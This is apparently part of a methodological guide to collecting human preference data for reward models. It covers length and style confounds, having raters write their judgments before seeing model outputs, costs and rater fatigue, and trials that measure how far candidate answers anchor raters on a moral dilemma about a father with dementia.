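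Human and model answers often differ so much in length that the team needs to account for it. Asking the physicians to stretch 77 words to 186 would only have added padding, so it is better to ask the model for shorter answers. The team should also vary which answer is longer, and could make it the human one in about half of the pairs. Lyu and colleagues did something similar when they compared each baseline answer with equal numbers of longer and shorter ones.

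Another option is to correct for length afterwards. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) does this for HealthBench scores with a penalty that grows with length. On the test's hardest questions, the correction lowered the medical model KMed-31B's ranking against two leading models, putting it behind both. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for one of the two models. But such a correction also penalises answers that are long because they contain more useful advice.

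Formatting is easier to equalise. The team can remove headings, bold type, bullet points and opening pleasantries from every answer, and correct the spelling in the human ones. It can also ask the model to write more plainly. In one arm of their experiment, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used a method that finds over-explained passages in an AI answer and rewrites them. The majority took these versions for the human answer in 31.1% of pairs, up from 6.7%, and preferred them in 67.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the preference did not clearly rise, but plainer writing does not appear to have made the answers less popular.

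Confidence of tone is harder to match, and it can mislead raters. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to write either assertively or cautiously. In the assertive outputs, the researchers found factual errors 24.6% of the time, but ordinary raters reported them only 2.2% of the time. In the cautious outputs, the researchers found errors 12.5% of the time and raters reported them 7.1% of the time. A carer who writes "this may not work on his bad days" could lose to a model answer that sounds more certain. The team should leave her doubts in and prompt the model to include uncertainty in its answers too.

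If the team wants a version like D, it can have a model rewrite the human answer in the assistant's style. The writer should check that the advice is unchanged, since a rewrite could easily drop the condition about not denying the death.

### Who judges, and how many answers to collect

Raters should not judge their own answers. The writer of C would recognise it, and people who wrote their own ideas first in the experiment by Qin and colleagues felt more ownership of the result. Her vote for C would therefore be weak evidence of its quality. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional experts to do the grading. In a smaller project, raters can judge each other's answers instead. The writer of C still compares A with B, but only other raters judge C. Those raters should record their own first judgments before they see it.

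Two human answers per prompt are much more useful than one. With two human answers and two model answers, there are six possible pairs, one of which compares the two human answers. Both answers in that pair have roughly the same plain style, so a rater's choice depends more on the advice. If C beats a human answer that recommends going along with the father, the reward model can learn something about *w*₁ without interference from a style penalty. One person may still write better than the other, but that difference will not favour the same kind of advice on every prompt.

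A second answer also guards against treating one person's view as the human view. Even the professional translators in the study by Fomicheva and Specia, who all followed the same guidelines, produced versions with an average similarity of only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a share *q* of people hold some view, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen writers holds it is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

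If one person in five holds a view, the chance that at least one randomly chosen writer holds it is 20% with one writer, 36% with two and 67% with five. Adding writers at random is a slow way to find minority views, and every extra answer gives raters more to read. The team can find these views faster by using first judgments to identify raters whose verdicts or considerations are furthest from the model's usual answer, then asking two of them to write answers.

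### When the model's answer is better

On many prompts, the model's answer will be better than the human-written one, and the team should record that result too. If the team threw out the comparisons that human answers lost, the reward model would learn to always prefer human answers, even careless ones.

Each choice is less informative when the result is lopsided. If raters pick the human answer with probability *p*, the information that one choice gives about the gap in scores is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when raters are evenly split. When the human answer loses 95% of the time, each choice gives only about a fifth as much information as it would at an even split. If a trial run shows human answers losing that often on some type of prompt, the team should stop paying for full answers there and collect considerations instead.

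On moral prompts, the team should also check what raters thought before they saw the answers. Suppose most raters recorded a first judgment close to C's advice, but most then chose A. They may have found a good reason in A, such as its suggestion that the daughter stay with him while he takes in the news, or they may have preferred its smoother writing. Their stated reasons will help distinguish these explanations, and comparing A with D will help more.

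The team can also put the human idea into the model's answer. It takes A, adds a sentence suggesting that the daughter ask her father what he misses, and has raters compare the new version with the original. The two answers share a style and differ only in that suggestion and one sentence of length, so the gap between their scores is *w*₁. A similar division of labour worked well in the story-writing experiment by Li and colleagues, where people supplied the plan and AI did the writing. If the new version also loses, the raters have probably rejected the idea itself, which C's loss could not have shown.

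## Time, pay and fatigue

Asking raters for anything beyond the ordinary comparison, from a slider setting to a full answer, takes more of their time. On a fixed budget, the team then has to use fewer raters or fewer prompts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the extra time costs and whether raters still write anything useful after an hour.

### What comparisons and written answers cost

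The time for one comparison depends mostly on how much there is to read. In a pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta et al., 2026), software engineers chose between short pieces of code at a rate of about 90 pairs an hour, or 40 seconds a pair. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen et al., 2025), online workers took 100 seconds to compare two answers of about 250 words each, including answering seven questions about the pair. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) also had a long source document to consult, and a simple choice took them 419 seconds. Moral questions take a long time even when the text is short. Participants in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) spent a median of 14 minutes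 on two dilemmas, including the consent form and attention checks.

Academic projects pay much less than companies. Gienapp and colleagues paid $13 to $14 an hour, and *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), a multilingual study of moral dilemmas, paid about $13. The vendor that supplied raters to Zhang and colleagues set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, one human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. He estimates that a smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and expects the buyer to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones.

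Published estimates of how much time a short justification adds vary widely. When CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark the passages they liked or disliked, tick reasons and briefly explain their choice, each pair took only 9% longer. Mokhova and colleagues estimated that each written rationale took ten minutes, 15 times as long as the choice itself. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. CH-Wang's raters had just read everything closely and mostly ticked boxes, whereas Mokhova's went back to code they had rated earlier and wrote out their reasons. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), raters spent a median of 82 seconds on each example and wrote comments averaging 57 characters, about the length of one consideration in the daughter's case.

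All of these people were reacting to a text in front of them, whereas a rater who writes before seeing the model output has to think of her points unprompted, which may take longer. But showing model output first does not reliably save time, as the New York labelling experiment showed.

Full answers cost several times as much as comparisons. Gienapp and colleagues' writers took just over ten minutes to write each 250-word answer, about six times as long as judging a pair. They earned $2.50 per answer, and the pilot, platform fees and tax raised the cost to $2.89. GPT-4o wrote the same number of answers, 903, for $23 in total. The rater's reply to the daughter is less than a quarter as long as one of these answers, but Gienapp's writers had 20 search results to draw on.

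A team should time its own form before setting pay. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that 20 simple choices took workers 26 minutes instead of the expected ten, which cut their pay from a planned $8.70 an hour to $3.33.

### One budget, three protocols

Every number in this example is an assumption. Raters earn $30 an hour. A comparison takes 4 minutes and costs $2. Recording a verdict and considerations first adds 1.5 minutes and raises the cost to $2.75, while writing a full answer first adds 12 minutes and raises it to $8. The team can spend $24 on each prompt.

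Suppose also that the errors in raters' final judgments correlate less when raters write more beforehand. The earlier formula for correlated errors then gives the variance of the average judgment as a share of a single rater's variance.

| Protocol | Raters for $24 | Assumed correlation | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 12 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Verdict and considerations first | 8 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
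| Full answer first | 3 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Under the assumed correlations, eight raters who write considerations do much better than twelve who write nothing, and three who write full answers do slightly worse than the twelve. Nobody has measured these correlations in preference comparisons, and other assumptions change the ranking.

| Assumed correlations, in the same order | Comparison only | Considerations first | Full answer first |
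|---|---|---|---|
| Little anchoring to begin with (0.1, 0.09, 0.08) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring that writing first barely reduces (0.3, 0.28, 0.25) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Strong anchoring that writing first mostly removes (0.5, 0.1, 0.05) | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The break-even point is easy to find. Let $r_o$ be the correlation when raters see the outputs first and $r_c$ the correlation when they write considerations first. Eight raters then beat twelve if

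$$r_o - r_c > \frac{1 - r_o}{21}$$

The right-hand side is never above 0.05, so considerations are worth collecting if they make raters even slightly more independent. Full answers are harder to justify this way. Even if their errors were completely independent, three raters would have a variance of 0.33, which is lower than the plain comparison's only if $r_o$ is above 0.27. The main reason to collect full answers is to find advice that no candidate gives, which the variance does not measure.

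The assumed times matter as much as the correlations. If considerations added only 9% to the cost, as CH-Wang's markings did, $24 would pay for 11 raters and the variance would fall to 0.18. If considerations took ten minutes, like Mokhova's rationales, $24 would pay for only three raters and the variance would be 0.40, which is worse than with the comparison alone.

The example also assumes that a single rater's error variance is the same under every protocol. Writing a full answer may make people judge more carefully, but it would have to cut their error variance by about 42% to match the considerations protocol. The formula still counts real differences of opinion as error.

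### How tired raters write

Survey research gives reason to doubt the budget's assumption that a rater's last entry of the day is as good as her first. Survey researchers use the term "satisficing" for giving an answer that is just good enough to move on. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, tested how a question's position in a web survey affects the answers. Near the end, people skipped more questions, wrote less in reply to open ones and varied their ratings less, according to Revilla and Hoehne's (2020) summary of the results.

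The evidence on overall length is weaker. In the same survey, according to *Surely Shorter is Better?*, 75% of people started when the invitation announced a length of 10 minutes, 65% when it announced 20 and 62% when it announced 30. But Sandelin (2022) cites several studies in which unannounced length made no difference to participation. An Austrian experiment reported in *Surely Shorter is Better?* cut a questionnaire from about 50 minutes to 35, and the response rate rose only slightly.

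A rater-first form is more exposed to fatigue than an ordinary comparison because it asks an open question on every item. By her fifteenth prompt, the rater who wrote that the father "may be asking because he is lonely" may be writing "feelings matter", which would fit all fifteen. If other tired raters fall back on the same platitudes, they may stop thinking of anything beyond what the candidates contain, and their errors will become more alike. In the budget above, the form's advantage over a plain comparison disappears once $r_c$ rises from 0.1 to about 0.27. Bored raters are also more tempted to let a chatbot write the entry.

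In the largest study of long-term raters, accuracy barely changed over time but wording became more repetitive. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million short pieces of work on images, some from people who had kept at it for months. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, 98% of image descriptions were correct at the start and 97% at the end. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82% to 78% in descriptions, and from 61% to 54% in questions about images. About 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions ended up with stock sentences that suited almost any picture. Those sentences were still correct, so a check for accuracy would have passed them. Moral questions, such as what a daughter owes her father, are harder than describing a picture and may tire people sooner.

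Most raters do not stay long enough to get tired. In a follow-up experiment by Hata and colleagues, fewer than 10% of workers were still going by the 50th task. In the original data, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work, and the long-serving ones were older and more often women than the platform's workforce as a whole. If rater *i* supplies a share $w_i$ of all judgments, the pool represents opinion about as well as

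$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

raters who contribute equally. If 20 of 100 raters split 90% of the work evenly and the other 80 split the rest, this comes to about 25. Zhang and colleagues' raters completed a median of 26 conversations each, but a few completed many more. A cap on items per rater prevents this, though the team then has to recruit and train more people.

### Signs to watch and limits to set

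Falling agreement is a poor sign of fatigue by itself. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the students gave longer and longer runs of the same label. But the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. The later batches also ran into end-of-term deadlines. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together, which would have inflated the early agreement.

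Runs of identical choices need a baseline as well. If option *i* makes up a share $p_i$ of a rater's choices and the items come in random order, the average run has length

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

Given the final mix of labels in the Setswana data, runs of the same label would average 1.6 by chance. The students' runs averaged 1.7 to 1.9 in the last batches, which is only a little longer. If a rater picks the left-hand and right-hand candidates equally often, runs of the same choice should average two by chance.

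| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Formulaic entries | Share of unique two-word sequences across consecutive entries | Similar prompts |
| Thin entries | Words per entry and rate of "no view", by position in the session | Harder prompts late in the session |
| Repeated choices | Average run length against the formula | One side really was better several times |
| Selective drop-out | First judgments of leavers and stayers on the same prompts | Better pay elsewhere |

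Speed is not a useful sign of rating quality. Hata's workers became about 25% faster at checking answers without becoming less accurate, and Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between speed and agreement. Removing raters who disagree with the rest is harmful on moral prompts. Gienapp and colleagues raised agreement from 0.19 to 0.41 by dropping roughly the quarter of judges that a statistical model scored as least competent, but on the daughter's question, such a filter could remove the people whose views are missing from the candidates.

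No published experiment appears to show how long preference raters can work before their own judgments deteriorate. In Gienapp's 25-minute sessions, agreement was the same in both halves. Otherwise, there are only the limits that projects chose. *CEI* (2026) had students rate 60 short scenarios in one sitting of 50 to 70 minutes. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) had people label memes in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes, and capped the day at 40 to 50 memes because raters said that beyond this they struggled with fine distinctions, especially about sarcasm and offensiveness. *MRMR* (2025) recommended at most ten questions a day, at ten minutes each.

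A break after about 45 minutes is a reasonable starting point. At the times assumed in the budget, a block of ten prompts needs about 15 minutes for the first judgments and 40 for the comparisons, so the break fits best just before the rater sees the model outputs. That way she writes while she is fresh. Writing ten full answers would take two hours, so three or four per sitting is more sensible.

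Changing the form's layout is unlikely to help much. *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing* (2023) compared three page layouts for several open questions among 2,300 people and found none clearly better. Asking raters for two considerations instead of five would probably help more.

Pay can also make tired raters' writing worse. At a flat $2.75 per item, a rater who cuts the time she spends on her considerations from 90 seconds to 30 earns about $37 an hour instead of $30. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that unmonitored raters will start saving effort. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the team then has to accept that some raters are slow.

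Stricter acceptance rules seem to affect which workers stay more than how well they work. In Hata's experiment, workers who had to score 96% on hidden test questions were no more accurate than those who had to score 70%. Of the 267 workers who had the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 quit after falling below it. Selecting accurate workers at the start is more promising, since accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average. For moral prompts, researchers could use a paid trial of five items to check whether a rater's considerations fit the prompt, without checking whether anyone agrees with those considerations.

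### Using the protocol on part of the data

A team that can't afford the full protocol on every prompt can use it selectively. These costs use the budget's assumptions, but with eight raters per prompt. They also assume that 30% of prompts are contested, and that the team identifies them by buying five one-minute verdicts on every prompt at 50 cents per verdict.

| Arrangement | Cost per prompt |
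|---|---|
| Comparison only | $16.00 |
| Considerations on every prompt | $22.00 |
| Full answers on every prompt | $64.00 |
| Full answers on a random tenth, considerations elsewhere | $26.20 |
| Considerations on contested prompts only | $20.30 |
| Full answers on contested prompts only | $32.90 |
| Two writers and eight separate judges | $28.00 or more |

A team can estimate how often the candidates miss something by collecting full answers on a random tenth of the prompts. If there are 1,000 prompts and raters' answers to 30 of the 100 sampled contain good advice that no candidate gave, the rate across all the prompts is probably between 21% and 39%. The team won't know which of the other 900 prompts have the problem, or what advice is missing. The prompts have to be chosen at random, because a team that picks the ones it already suspects will overestimate the rate.

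Work on mixing human and AI labels gives some support for targeting contested prompts. *Hybrid Preferences*, from the American research institute Ai2, describes a system that routes each item to either a person or a model. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that models trained with human effort focused on the hard items outperformed models trained on fully human-labelled data. Neither project aimed to reduce anchoring. Limiting considerations to contested prompts saves less than $2 a prompt, because considerations are cheap to collect and finding the contested prompts costs money. Limiting full answers to contested prompts nearly halves the cost.

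Contested prompts are hard to identify. Mokhova and colleagues asked for reasons only when a rater had a slight preference, but by then the rater has already seen the candidate outputs. Agreement among raters who see the outputs first doesn't show that a prompt is uncontested, because the outputs may have caused the agreement. The remaining option is to use judgments collected before raters see any outputs. But if one in five raters holds a minority view, a sample of five will miss it about a third of the time, and the team will then treat the prompt as settled.

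Separating writers from judges lets a team choose each group for its job. Gienapp and colleagues hired 34 writers and 420 judges. But judges who only compare answers see model output before they record anything, so the team has no before-and-after record for the people whose choices train the model. A small group of writers also has a narrow range of views, however many answers they write. The judges also have more to read. If two extra answers double their time, the cost rises from $28 to $44.

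Written first judgments also stay useful longer than comparisons do. Lambert explains that preference data works best when it compares answers from the current family of models, so a team has to buy new comparisons as its model changes. A list of criteria or a human answer depends only on the prompt, so the team can reuse it. If two human answers cost $12 in total and the team uses them with three successive models, the pair costs $4 per model. Raters are harder to reuse, because someone who has seen one model's candidates for the daughter's question can no longer give an independent first judgment on it.

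## Testing whether the protocol reduces anchoring

A rater-first protocol takes more work than a plain comparison, so a team should check that it works. The daughter's question has no answer key, but the team can still measure how much the candidate responses influence raters by randomly varying the recommendations in them.

### How far one rater moves

The usual measure of movement toward advice is the weight of advice described earlier:

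$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose a rater sets the slider to 30, reads a candidate whose advice belongs at 70, and then moves to 42. She has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3, which is ordinary. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

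The formula is undefined when the first judgment equals the advice. It gives a result below 0 when the rater moves away from the advice, and above 1 when the rater moves past it. In one of the studies in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, fewer than 3% of cases fell outside that range, and the researchers followed common practice and changed these to 0 or 1. This is riskier with moral ratings, which vary a lot at random. Suppose raters start at 30 and the advice is 70 but has no effect, so half drift up to 40 and half drift down to 20. Their weights are 0.25 and −0.25, which average zero. Changing the negative weights to 0 raises the average to 0.125, so the advice appears to have had an influence.

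Weight of advice cannot be used to compare the two protocols, because raters who see the output first have no first judgment to put in the formula. Most studies avoid this problem by collecting a first judgment from every participant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and in 20 of them, people answered before seeing the advice.

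A weight of 0.3 is not necessarily a mistake either, since a good reason should change people's judgments. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates how often a perfectly rational person would follow an AI that disagrees with her, but the calculation needs a correct answer as well as her own first judgment.

### A trial that can compare the protocols

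A team can work around the missing first judgments by comparing groups instead of individuals. It randomly assigns each rater to the rater-first or the output-first protocol. Within each protocol, a random half of the raters see two candidates that both recommend telling the father the truth, and the other half see two that both recommend the comforting untruth.

After comparing the candidates, everyone answers the same separate question: "When he asks where his wife is, should his daughter tell him that she has died?" The choice between candidates would not work as the measure, because the two halves chose between different answers. With invented figures, the share of raters who say yes might be:

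| Protocol | Candidates favour telling | Candidates favour the untruth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-first | 68% | 44% | 24 points |
| Rater-first | 59% | 49% | 10 points |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so each gap measures the influence of the candidates under that protocol. The difference between the gaps is the effect of the protocol, which here reduces that influence by 14 points.

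The experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* used half of this design. People randomly received advice for or against pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma, without first recording their own judgment. When the advice included an argument, 70% approved of pushing him after advice in favour and 27% after advice against, a gap of 43 points. A team comparing protocols would run this experiment both with and without a judgment recorded before the advice.

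With a slider, the same design gives a weight of advice for each group. Suppose every final judgment is a mix of the advice *a* and the judgment *f* that the rater would have made alone, with weight *w* on the advice. Because *f* has the same average in both halves, it cancels when the team subtracts one half's average final judgment from the other's:

$$\bar{F}_{\text{high}} - \bar{F}_{\text{low}} = w\,(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}})$$

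If the candidates' advice is at 80 and 20, and the final judgments average 58 and 43, then *w* is (58 − 43)/(80 − 20), or 0.25. The same calculation works for output-first raters. To choose the two positions, a team could follow *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, in which Jacowitz and Kahneman placed their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a group that saw no anchor. Raters who never see model outputs could supply those estimates.

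The trial probably overstates how much ordinary pairs influence raters, because the candidates in those pairs often disagree. A third group that sees one candidate of each kind would show how far raters shift in normal work.

The trial also misses any influence that the two leanings share. If all four candidates reduce the question to telling or not telling, they may narrow everyone's thinking without changing the gap. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) separates these effects in a mathematical model where an algorithm shortlists options and a person picks one. The shortlist can improve the final choice if the person ranks the options independently, but this benefit disappears if she anchors on the algorithm's ranking. Answering first might make a rater's ranking more independent. To look for narrowing, the team can ask everyone for considerations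 at the end and compare them with those of raters who saw no outputs.

### How many raters the trial needs

A difference between two gaps contains the random error of all four groups. With *n* raters in each group, and a share $p_i$ of group *i* saying yes, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

For the invented figures, the sum is 0.956. With 100 raters per group, the standard error is about 9.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the 14-point fall runs from about −5 to 33. A trial of this size would detect a true fall of 14 points only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the team needs

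$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.956}{0.14^2} \approx 380$$

raters per group, or about 1,500 in total.

Only a comparison between the output-first gap of 24 points and the rater-first gap of 10 points can test whether the protocol removed the influence, and with 100 raters per group that comparison would be inconclusive. A team could easily misread its results, because the output-first gap would be clearly significant on its own and the rater-first gap would not.

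The real effect may be much smaller than 14 points. Survey researchers have studied the similar question of whether asking for people's opinion before an experiment affects how much the experiment changes it. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found little difference across six studies. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this with 13,163 people across six experiments, including one on whether learning how little the United States spends on foreign aid raises support for it. Asking first shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

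A 20% reduction would lower the 24-point gap by less than 5 points, and detecting that would take about 3,200 raters per group. Writing considerations may protect raters more than answering a single survey question, but nobody has shown this. The protocol could also increase anchoring. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports two experiments that found larger effects when people answered twice, apparently because the second question gave them a chance to revise their views. The team should therefore test for a change in either direction, as the calculation above assumes.

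The easiest way to gain precision is to use more prompts. Suppose each rater judges ten prompts, and the team randomizes the leaning separately for each one. If any two of a rater's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the earlier formula for correlated errors shows that the ten answers are worth 5.3 independent ones. About 290 raters could then replace the 1,500. Each rater should stay in one protocol throughout, because the effects of one protocol could carry over to the other. Using several prompts also makes the team less likely to draw a general conclusion from one unusual question.

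Adjusting for first judgments can also reduce the number of raters needed, since they explain some of the variation in final judgments. In the three experiments by Jordan and colleagues that most resemble this trial, this adjustment cut the standard error by 31% to 48%. Here, only the rater-first half gives first judgments. A 40% cut in that half's standard error would lower the number of raters needed for a single prompt from 380 per group to about 260.

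The team should keep track of everyone it assigned, including those who quit. The rater-first form is more work, so impatient raters may quit it more often, and those who remain may be harder to sway. Excluding people after they have seen the candidates has the same risk. The ChatGPT experiment kept only people who could afterwards identify both the advice and its source. That rule makes sense for studying people who understood the advice, but in this trial it could remove different kinds of people from each protocol.

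### Separating anchoring from persuasion

A fall from 24 points to 10 could mean that raters resist the bare verdict, or that they have stopped listening to reasons. To find out which, the team can give a random half of the raters in each group candidates that state only a verdict, and the other half the same verdict with reasons. These invented results have the same fall of 14 points when the candidates give reasons, but different explanations:

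| Candidates | Output-first gap | Rater-first gap, result 1 | Rater-first gap, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| Verdict with reasons | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Output-first raters move 16 points for the verdict alone and another 8 for the reasons. In result 1, reasons still add 8 points, and the protocol has removed most of the influence of the bare verdict. In result 2, reasons add nothing, so committing first has stopped raters from responding to arguments. Only result 1 is a success. To tell the two apart, the team would need a large trial that pools many prompts, because with 380 raters in each of the eight groups, the standard error of that 8-point difference is about 7 points.

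In the ChatGPT experiment, the gap was 43 points when the advice came with an argument and 54 when it didn't, which is not a clear difference. Based on the reported group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding arguments runs from a reduction of about 25 points to an increase of 2 or 3. People still rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 compared with 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6). Asking raters whether the reasons were convincing therefore can't replace randomly varying whether they see reasons.

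A rater who follows a model's bare verdict is not always anchoring, since she may reasonably think that a current model knows more about dementia than she does. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, compares anchors to the sale price of the house next door, which is a sensible starting point for valuing a similar house but leads to error if the valuer adjusts too little from it.

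A stricter test uses a verdict that raters have no reason to follow. The team truthfully tells some raters that a coin toss decided which recommendation they would see. Any gap that remains is anchoring, because the toss contains no information about what the daughter should do. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler made a similar comparison by presenting the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than advice, but the anchors still shifted their judgments. The protocol works if it shrinks the gap for coin-toss verdicts and leaves the added effect of reasons intact.

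The rater-first half can also help show whether new information changed raters' judgments. Suppose a candidate includes a warning that the father will grieve again each time he hears the news. If learning this changes raters' judgments, those who had already listed it should shift less than those who had not. If both groups shift equally, the information probably did not cause the change. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised comparison, because raters who list more considerations may differ in other ways, and some leave out things they know.

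### Spotting raters who cling to their first judgment

A rater who ignores everything after her first judgment would reduce the gap to zero, so a team also needs to check whether raters still respond to relevant information. When it reveals the model output, it can add a new fact to the daughter's question for a random half of raters in each protocol, such as that the father once asked his family never to lie to him about a death. Because the fact comes from the daughter, ignoring it doesn't show independence from the model. If the fact raises support for telling him by 30 points among output-first raters but only 12 points among rater-first raters, the protocol has made raters cling to their first judgments.

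Prompts with known answers allow a more exact check. Raees and Papangelis describe one measure of how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and another of how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. Raters who cling to their first judgments will score low on switching and high on resisting.

Guo and colleagues distinguish between following the model too rarely and following it on the wrong items. Suppose a rater and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the model is right on 60, and the evidence is good enough to tell which. An ideal judge would follow the model on those 60 and answer all 100 correctly. A rater who also follows it 60 times, but is right to do so only 40 times, answers 60 correctly. She already follows the model as often as she should, so encouraging her to hold on to her first judgments more, or less, would not fix the problem.

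On moral prompts, the team can test whether raters defend their initial verdict. It can randomly assign raters who start at 40 to see candidates whose advice belongs at 20 or at 60. Both are 20 points away, but only 60 is across the midpoint. If raters move much less toward 60 than toward 20, they may be defending the side they chose. The arguments for 20 and 60 also differ, so the team should repeat the test with raters who start at 60, for whom 40 is across the midpoint. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) made a related comparison in pathology between AI advice that agreed with a person's earlier estimate and advice that did not.

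A stronger test deceives raters about which answer was theirs. In some trials of *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, researchers showed participants an opinion that was not theirs and presented it as their own first answer. A rater who defends such an answer never had reasons for it, so she is attached to it because she thinks it is hers. This test belongs in a small study, with the raters' consent and a full explanation afterwards, because in ordinary work it would corrupt the data and damage the raters' trust.

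Jordan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that effects are smaller in surveys because people cling to their first answers. People should find it easiest to stick to an answer they have just given, so asking first should reduce the effect most when the two questions are close together. Instead, each extra item between the questions shrank the effect by about another 1%. But these respondents had only ticked an answer, and a rater who has written out her considerations may feel more committed to them.

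### Measures that mislead

As with suggested labels, raters can agree more often under the worse protocol, so choosing a protocol by agreement alone can be a mistake. In the invented trial, two output-first raters who saw candidates with the same leaning would give the same answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 51% under the rater-first protocol.

Confidence has a similar problem, as the New York labelling experiment showed. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% with it. Output-first raters may therefore sound more confident just because they have read an answer. Rater-first raters may also become more confident, either because they have thought longer or because they are defending what they wrote, so a difference in either direction is hard to interpret.

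A model's score against assisted labels is an even worse measure, because the model's influence on the raters inflates it. If a team switches to rater-first and that influence falls, the same model will seem to have got worse. Reward models need care too, since the test pairs can share the bias of the training pairs. To compare reward models trained on data from the two protocols, the team should test both on the same set of new judgments. For the verdict itself, those judgments can come from raters who never saw a model's answer. Choices between candidates are harder to keep free of the model's influence, because raters must read both answers to compare them.
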